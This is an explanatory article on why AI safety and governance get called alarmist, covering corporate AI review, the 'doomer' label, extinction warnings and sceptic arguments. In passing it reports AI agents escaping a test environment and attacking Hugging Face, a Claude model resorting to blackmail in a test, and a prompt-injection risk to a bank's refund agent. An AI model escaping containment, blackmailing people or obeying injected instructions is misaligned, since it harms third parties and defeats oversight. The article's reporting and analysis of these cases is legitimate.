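# Why AI safety and AI governance are seen as alarmist or over-cautious, and how that affects their adoption by businesses

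## AI safety, AI governance and the "doomer" label

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, from ordinary failures (a chatbot that gives a customer false information) to catastrophe. AI governance is the rules and procedures for overseeing AI, some written by governments and others by companies for themselves. Both fields have a reputation for exaggerating danger. Critics call people who warn about AI alarmists, and inside companies, the staff who review AI systems can seem to slow down everyone else's work. This reputation may affect businesses' decisions, because a manager who thinks AI oversight comes from panic or bureaucracy has a reason to skip it, or to announce it and not carry it out.

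Some writers use "AI safety" more narrowly. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, an explainer for a business technology audience, reserves the term for people worried about long-term dangers, above all the existential risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It uses "AI ethics" for work on existing harms, such as racial bias in hiring software. Companies can rarely keep the two separate, because the same review has to cover biased answers, leaked data and software that does things nobody authorised.

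Governance practices are the steps a company takes to oversee its own AI: keeping an inventory of its systems, assessing their risks, reviewing them before launch, monitoring them afterwards and sometimes having an auditor check this process. Governance staff are the employees responsible for this work, under titles such as responsible AI, AI ethics, risk or compliance. Governance adoption means putting these practices into use. AI adoption means bringing AI tools into the company's work, and a company can do either faster than the other. Most companies only use AI. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the few that build the most capable models, and the public argument about extinction is mostly about them.

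### How a company reviews an AI system

Suppose a retail bank wants to put an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, on its customer-service chat. The agent can look up balances, freeze a lost card and refund fees of up to $50. The bank is buying it from a software vendor, which built it on a frontier developer's model.

The product manager starts by entering the agent in the bank's AI inventory, a list of all the AI systems it uses. The entry names the person who owns the system, the vendor, the model and its version, the data the agent can read and the actions it can take. This is clerical work, but if the vendor announces a security flaw, the bank can use the inventory to find which of its systems have it.

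The next step is the risk assessment, in which governance staff and the product team work out who the agent could harm and how badly. It might quote the wrong overdraft fee, give a customer's balance to an impostor, or serve people worse when their English is poor. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, and so get it to issue refunds. The team rates each risk by likelihood and severity, and the ratings determine how much testing the agent needs. An agent that can move money needs much more scrutiny than a tool that summarises internal meeting notes, which might need only a short form and a signature.

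To test the agent, staff run several hundred real customer questions through it and compare its answers with the bank's terms. Other testers spend a week trying to trick it. The team has agreed in advance what counts as a pass. Suppose the agent gets the fees right but pays a refund to an impostor in 6 of 200 attempts. A fraudster can automate even a trick that works only 3% of the time, so the engineers change the design to make the customer confirm any refund in the bank's own app. The testers then repeat the impostor attempts.

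A senior manager then has to sign off and accept the remaining risk in writing. The manager can refuse or attach conditions. For example, the bank might open the agent to 5% of customers for the first month and give every customer a way to reach a human.

After launch, staff read a sample of conversations each week, track complaints and refunds, and have the authority to switch the agent off. When the vendor moves to a newer model, the bank tests the agent again because the earlier results apply to the old model.

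Companies usually take the outline of such a review from one of two documents. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance that sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. At the bank, "map" covers working out what the agent does and whom it could harm, "measure" covers the tests, and "manage" covers the design change, the launch conditions and the monitoring. "Govern" covers who has the authority to decide any of this. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and records through which an organisation controls its AI. An outside auditor can certify a company against the ISO standard but not the NIST framework, and the company can show that certification to its customers.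 The bank can follow either document without taking a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. It does have to decide for itself how much fraud it will accept, because neither document sets a pass mark for the impostor test.

### Two reputations

The bank's reviewer can get a reputation for being over-cautious without ever mentioning catastrophe. The product manager wanted to launch at the start of the quarter, and the reviewer asked for two more weeks to repeat the impostor tests. If the launch goes well, the two weeks look like a waste, because everyone can see the delay but not the fraud it prevented. Extra review is sometimes wasteful, for example when a reviewer puts the meeting-notes tool through the same process as the refund agent.

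Outside advocates, by contrast, have a reputation for being doomsday-minded. They warn publicly that AI could kill or disempower everyone, and they are often talking about systems more powerful than any that exist. They direct their demands mainly at frontier developers and governments. Even if all those demands were met, a bank would still have to check whether its AI agent pays refunds to impostors.

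People easily confuse AI governance staff with those who warn of extinction, because both groups talk about "risk" and "safety" and both sometimes recommend waiting. At a frontier developer, the same person may oversee the company's models and also warn the public about extinction on social media. At the bank, the two groups overlap little and may disagree. Several of the ethics specialists TechTarget interviewed work on bias and accountability, as governance staff do every day, and regard talk of extinction as a distraction from that work. Whether the bank's tests were worth the two weeks they took is a separate question from how likely a catastrophe is, so a mistake about one is not evidence about the other.

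### What "doomer" means, and who says it

"Doomer" was internet slang before people applied it to AI. It meant someone who expected society to collapse from peak oil, overpopulation, nuclear weapons or some other global problem, and who was usually fatalistic about it. The fatalism doesn't fit the AI case well, because most people now called doomers spend their time trying to prevent the outcome they fear.

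The "doomer" label covers at least two views. One is that catastrophe is plausible enough to act on. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), holds a view of this kind. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who says 10% thinks that humanity will probably survive the decade, but that the risk is far too large to ignore. The other view is that catastrophe is very likely unless development stops. Its best-known advocate is the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studied the AI safety scene in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget that opinions there ranged from seeing catastrophe as "highly probable" to seeing it as merely possible.

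People in that scene often state their view as "p(doom)", the probability they assign to an existential catastrophe from AI. The term goes back to about 2009 and came into wide use in 2023. The numbers are hard to compare because people count different outcomes as doom and have different periods in mind. They are also personal judgements about an event with no precedent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* cautioned that probabilities like Hubinger's are not measurements, and that plenty of serious researchers give much lower ones.

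Critics use "doomer" both for people who think an AI disaster is nearly certain and for people who think it less likely, though the two groups may want different things. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain has good reason to want AI not built at all, rather than built more carefully. Someone with a lower estimate may believe that the odds depend on how companies develop AI, and may even run such a company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that developers and governments can make the risks very small.

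The word "doomer" comes mostly from opponents. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told TechTarget that much of its popularity is due to accelerationists, who hold that faster AI development is good and that slowing it does harm. Green called the word "a group signifier", meaning that it marks the speaker as a member of one camp and the target as a member of the other. Kaplan had never heard anyone in AI safety use it of themselves, but some people in those circles do say it among themselves, without malice, as shorthand for a familiar set of beliefs. By September 2026 the business press was using it too. Lichtenberg (2026) applied it to a researcher's resignation in the *Fortune* headline *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

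Safety researchers who reject the word "doomer" have substantive reasons. One is that it treats a conclusion as an identity. A person who puts the risk at 10% on today's evidence might say 3% next year, but a "doomer" who changes an estimate can seem to be switching sides. The word also has no agreed meaning. Some people reserve it for those who think catastrophe is more than 80% likely, while others apply it to anyone who worries about the subject, so a claim about "doomers" can be true under one definition and false under another. Jacob Coxon, the researcher in the *Fortune* headline, also objects that the word makes an ordinary opinion within the industry sound eccentric. "The word doom is kind of silly," Coxon said in an interview for Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, given that serious industry leaders are on record as expecting that AI could cause extinction.

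There is also a case for using "doomer". The movement has money and a political programme, so people need a short name for it, and its members have not settled on one. "AI pessimist", a common suggestion, would also cover the linguist Emily Bender, who is deeply pessimistic about AI for quite different reasons and dismisses talk of extinction. "Doomer" will probably survive because it has no agreed replacement, but readers should ask which of the two views the speaker means.

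### How the extinction warnings reached the public

Researchers had argued about extinction from AI for years before 2023, largely among themselves. Two public statements that spring changed this.

The first came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

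The letter called for a pause only in the race to ever larger models and said that this did not mean a pause in AI development in general, so it is wrong to remember it as a demand to stop AI. The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter, which raises propaganda and lost jobs alongside the fear that humans might lose control of their civilisation. The letter also contains a long list of ordinary governance measures: new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output, auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm. Auditing and liability would affect a company like the bank, and neither involves a pause.

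The second statement was solely about extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published it on 30 May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, who all head frontier developers, also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

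The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that calls for no law, pause or spending. Its preamble explains that the organisers kept it short because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion and show those who share the concern how many others do. The statement's brevity and lack of demands help to explain why such a range of people signed it. They also limit what the signatures can prove, because someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility could sign as sincerely as someone who expects it. Amodei signed it, although he thought the pause proposed two months earlier made little sense.

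More warnings followed over the next three years, several of them from people leaving frontier developers. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. By Lichtenberg's count, Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Willison (2026) recorded that 1,324 employees of frontier developers publicly asked the US government on 28 July to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

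Coxon's resignation reached a far larger public. Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic, and announced the decision to leave on the social platform X on Tuesday 8 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed any rival would be less careful. Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake, and told Mills that Anthropic had not, so far as Coxon had seen, compromised safety to keep up with competitors. Coxon was afraid of the effects that competitive pressure would have in the future.

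Coxon's post alarmed many people, but its request was modest. Coxon urged researchers at the labs to stop telling themselves that "it's happening anyway" and to "call for different conditions", without saying what those conditions should be. Two senior colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed the account within a day. Hubinger, whose 10% estimate comes from that exchange, added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that concern at AI developers tends to rise with seniority.

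By 10 September the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on legislation to restrict the most powerful systems. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument explains why the post drew more attention than earlier resignations, since more senior people had made much the same argument. One explanation in *Fortune* is that the American public had turned against data centres earlier in the year, which gave Coxon a readier audience than Leike had. The other is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a claim coming to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the view count is good evidence of how many people saw the warning but not of whether it is right.

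The following weekend, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and attempts to shape regulation in its own favour. Amodei goes further than before in the essay, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. Amodei's view had changed because AI was by then speeding up the development of its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a stronger set of agents with the same faults might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

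The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check safety practices from within, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements between competitors difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance.

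Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting, and argues that a slowdown is worth more now than in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. The essay compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models show the faults that researchers want to understand, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

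Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. In November Amodei followed the essay with an outline for legislation on frontier AI. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. In the same text Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

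## The case that safety warnings are alarmist

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the work on neural networks that led to today's AI. He is now the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about it. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He considers the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents did what people had asked, and blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained them, which "were leaky and horribly designed". He also called Amodei "deluded".

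On 12 October 2026 LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over people. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he also said developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. That comparison lends considerable support to the case for caution, because jets are safe thanks to decades of crash investigations and long testing before a new model carries passengers.

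Sceptics have four main reasons, each independent of the others, for thinking the warnings alarmist: forecasts of extinction rest on long chains of assumptions, no event seems able to refute those forecasts, the people who make them belong to one small community, and AI spreads slowly enough for society to adapt.

### Long chains of assumptions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that AI already does harm and poses many real risks, but that extinction by 2030 is not one of them. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that machines want to take over, are far more intelligent than people, and cannot be unplugged. He argues that people who warn of extinction must still explain how the machines would then kill every human being, and says he has never seen any of them do this with any sophistication. The best attempt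 he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of the extinction itself weak.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, has a similar complaint about Hinton. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he summarizes Hinton's argument in three steps. Hinton reasons that we have worked out how the brain works, so we can reproduce it in silicon. We can then make as many copies as we like and combine what they learn, and the combined learning will grow exponentially until it becomes superintelligence. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan said. This is too sweeping, because developers already run many copies of one model at once, but the claims about the brain and exponential growth are much more doubtful.

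*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, disputes the most important step in the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream. It argues that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI model, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu think this is closer to bringing up a child, whose values are fairly predictable from the culture around it.

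A forecast becomes less likely with each uncertain step it depends on. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong in turn, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. For the total to reach 95%, each step would need a probability above 99%. A long chain is therefore a serious problem for anyone who is nearly certain of catastrophe, but someone like Hubinger can reach 10% from steps that are only fairly likely. The calculation also assumes that there is only one route to catastrophe, and any further route raises the total.

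The complaint that nobody has observed a mechanism was stronger before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company. Until then, such behavior had mostly appeared in thought experiments. Jordan and LeCun both blame bad engineering, and Jordan says that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. They are probably right about the cause, but this is only partly reassuring, because the warnings assume that companies in a race will do some bad engineering.

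Marcus's question about how machines would kill everyone still has no good answer. Worriers often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. That explains the missing details, but it isn't evidence that a conflict with machines would be like chess, where skill alone decides the result. Killing eight billion people would also take factories, weapons or pathogens, and time in which people could fight back.

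### Where the sceptic and the worrier part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) developed a way to find the exact premises on which the two sides differ. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They used long interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, recorded from April 2018 to March 2026, with many prominent people on both sides.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately analysed what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their results with the source and made the final decision. The models first summarised each guest's statements, then broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. They labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, and added unstated premises that an argument needed. The analysis produced 1,943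 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk.

Next, the models paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. For each contradiction, they searched for the premises that clashed. They also checked whether settling one clash would also settle another. Koçak and colleagues use the term "root disagreement" for a clash that does not depend on any other.

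| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two columns differ because speakers clash more often over some kinds of claims than others. Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements. The two sides argue much less about present facts or about whether extinction would be bad.

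One of the pairs sets LeCun against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. LeCun starts from the premise that superintelligence will emerge gradually. He argues that new technologies have always prompted countermeasures, and that AI breakthroughs spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. People will also have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, which will block those attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He concludes that the risks are manageable. Yampolskiy starts from the premise that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. He argues that keeping such a system safe for ever would be like writing the most complex software in history without bugs and keeping it bug-free for a century. Nobody could try again after a failure that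 caused extinction, as people can after an ordinary security failure.

The chains of argument first differ on whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of their other disagreements follow from this one. Two more are independent of it, namely whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether we can learn anything from the history of countermeasures about disasters that leave no survivors.

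Two doctoral students checked the extracted chains against 30 of the summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. Their check did not cover the clashes between chains, which the models identified, and podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts. The study is still useful for judging the complaint about long chains. Across all the AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, so the sceptics' chains are nearly as long. LeCun's confidence also depends on forecasts, including one about assistants that would have to be as clever as their attackers.

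Barnett and colleagues make the sceptics' case well when they argue that AI will progress gradually enough for people to notice faults and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers will get only one try, because methods that work on a weak AI must still work the first time an AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line between the two. They point out that Microsoft is neither easy to shut down nor able to take over the world, and say that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range. The Hugging Face attack is consistent with their view, since it was a serious failure that the world survived. But gradual progress does not guarantee that developers will fix enough between failures for the next ones to be survivable too.

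### Claims that nothing could refute

Barnett and colleagues say that a theory which predicts only what future superintelligent systems will do, and nothing about the systems before them, is "functionally unfalsifiable". If AI kills nobody this year, a person who expects doom can say that it was not yet powerful enough, and can say the same next year. Barnett and colleagues compare such a theory to the suspicion that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. The colleague's friendly manner would be consistent with the plot, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

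Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of "alien drives" predicts the behavior of some existing models, such as a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a version of Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are thoroughly human, so the examples fit a theory of human drives better. They have a point, but a system with human vices and superhuman abilities would still be unsafe.

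How much a year without a catastrophe should count against a warning depends on how likely the warning said a catastrophe was. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10% and another puts it at practically zero, a listener might start out thinking them equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, the listener should still give the first person a 47% chance of being right. If that person had said 95%, the chance would fall to about 5%. The 10% estimate is hard to refute, as is any estimate of a rare event, and the sceptic's estimate is just as hard to confirm. The charge of alarmism is fair against anyone who is nearly certain of doom but gives no date, because no particular year can prove them wrong.

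In August 2025 two officials in the Trump administration took the opposite line, that the forecasts could be tested and had failed. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many users after months of promotion. One of the officials, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to his post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in areas like coding or mathematics. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) includes his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

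Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever humans can, "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes him in its introduction to interviews with 20 people who work on AI safety and governance. That year, most of them had moved their forecasts for AGI slightly later, but they did not accept that their case had failed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said even AGI within 30 years would be a huge matter and deserve many people's work.

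GPT-5 was also a poor test. According to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, OpenAI might have avoided the bad headlines by using the name GPT-5 for an earlier model, o3, and it had signalled that larger models were coming. Sacks had good evidence against the prediction that one company's system would race ahead of all the others. But that lead was predicted for when AI had taken over much of its own development, which had not yet happened. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI was speeding up work on its successors. Close competition between models also doesn't show whether people can control any of them.

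The two sides can agree in advance on tests of their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. People who commit to such questions have answered the charge that nothing could prove them wrong.

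### A small and closed community

David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, responded to Coxon's resignation in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). He grants that the people sounding the alarm are sincere and that their warnings are more than marketing hype, but says their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. He argues that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, which formed online around techniques for thinking more clearly. Its members' careers, fortunes and romantic relationships, he says, are all tied to that community. In his view, they have "all talked themselves into the same extreme belief structures" and are ideologues rather than impartial experts.

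Other sceptics criticise the same circle more harshly. Jordan says that many young staff at AI companies are naive, have never built real products with proper discipline, and sit around discussing science fiction as people did in Parisian cafés in the 1920s. LeCun blames effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. He told Forlini that it is "super toxic" and that its followers inside AI companies suffer from a "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions. LeCun counts Amodei among these followers, but Amodei denies being an adherent.

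Karpf's argument has a sound statistical basis. If *n* people each estimate a risk and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. If each of the 1,324 employees who signed the July statement had estimated the risk, and their errors had a correlation of just 0.1, their average would be only as accurate as that of about ten independent estimates. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it could easily exceed 0.1 among people who read the same essays and go to the same parties.

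However, concern about AI extends well beyond this circle. Hinton and Bengio did not come to their views through the Rationalist community, and Jordan himself says that Bengio is "a little different" because he does practical work on safety. Bengio was still warning the public in November 2026, when CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Surveys of AI researchers also cover far more people than the Bay Area scene.

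For *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together specialists in existential risks and "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of prediction. They gave both groups incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much. This supports Karpf to some extent, because arguments that convince people inside the field did not convince skilled forecasters outside it. But the sceptics were just as hard to persuade as the specialists.

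Karpf's argument is a reason to discount the number of signatures and resignations, but it does not show that the risk is low. A closed group can be right, and the only way to find out is to examine its arguments. Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's methods closer to theology than science, but warn that it is unfair to dismiss the pair simply as religious leaders. Karpf himself still wants to slow the AI industry down by opposing new data centres, because he fears that companies will make everything worse in a rush towards an imaginary future.

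### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most detailed alternative to the doomers' view. They introduced it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a tool like electricity or the internet rather than as something akin to a separate species. They still consider this "normal" technology important. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said, "We're not AI skeptics," and compared AI's likely effects to those of the industrial revolution.

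Their main claim is that better models do not change society by themselves. Someone has to turn a new capability into a product, and organisations then have to change how they work before the product has much effect. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years because researchers have to give the drug to patients and see what happens. These delays give people time to notice harm and respond. Narayanan put the case to a wider audience in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The title also suggests an answer to the chess comparison, which is that a very clever system may still lack the means to achieve its goals.

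The argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. After GPT-5's release, some readers came round to Narayanan and Kapoor's view because the model had disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these readers that they might have misunderstood that view. In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly. They wrote it in November 2026 to launch a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They criticise both AI executives who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They see alignment as only one of many defences that society needs, and they think the most neglected is resilience, the ability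 to withstand harm and recover from it.

Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. They think AI has advanced much faster on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced. They intend to repeat such tests with newer models.

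Critics focus on the same condition. The pseudonymous theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AI systems. If it does, an organisation's slowness matters less, because AI can also reorganise it. This is most likely to begin in AI research. Narayanan told his audience of machine-learning researchers that their field was the first to face the question of how to adapt.

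Slow adoption also gives little protection against an AI that acts on people who never chose to use it. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents to be attacked by them. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms that arise when organisations adopt AI in their own work, and weaker for attacks and for events inside a frontier developer. For example, it gives a bank installing a refund agent good reason to think it has time to test the agent properly, but it does not justify skipping the test.

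## The case that safety advocacy obstructs innovation

Accelerationists think the extinction warnings are harmful as well as exaggerated, because the warnings lead to laws that slow AI down. They argue that slower AI makes people poorer and leads to deaths that could have been prevented. They object mainly to legislation and slower development, rather than to the checks a company runs on its own software.

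### The accelerationist argument

The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. The manifesto gave existing accelerationist ideas the backing of one of Silicon Valley's most powerful investors. Andreessen borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, and his list of "patron saints" includes BasedBeffJezos, the pseudonym of a founder of an online movement called effective accelerationism.

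Andreessen begins by arguing that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can supply it forever. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value, which means that the public bears almost all of the loss from a delay. The finding also supports the case for regulation, because a company may likewise bear only a small part of the harm its technology does, which is a standard reason for regulating it.

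Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Suppose AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and a law delays this by one year. The delay would then lead to 10 million more deaths. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the delay would still save lives in expectation if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 10 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.12 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could easily believe that an extra year of safety research would achieve that, while someone who puts it at zero would see no benefit to weigh against the deaths. People therefore can't settle much with this argument until they agree on the size of the risk, and it applies only to laws that delay useful AI.

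Andreessen's objection to early rules comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners lack the knowledge that buyers and sellers have. Legislators who write rules for a new technology must guess which uses will turn out to be dangerous. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be held back until its safety is clear, for blocking civilian nuclear power. Some people who are not accelerationists share part of this concern. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* criticises the European Union's AI Act for assuming that regulators can identify risks in advance and that those risks will stay the same in every setting. It favours testing policies in small pilots and revising them as harms appear, but acknowledges the objection that a catastrophe may leave no second chance.

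Andreessen's last argument for speed in the manifesto is that "technologically weak liberal democracies lose to their autocratic rivals". This is a good reason for a country not to slow down alone. It has much less force against rules that barely affect a developer's speed, or against rules that rivals also follow, which is why Amodei wants any international slowdown to be verifiable.

### Vance in Paris

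Sixteen months after the manifesto, the same arguments were US government policy. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the title of an earlier summit. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents, a version of the regulatory capture charge.

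In the speech's best-known line, Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said that safety concerns do not all "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). Supporters mostly liked the speech for its attack on caution. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as "a full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation.

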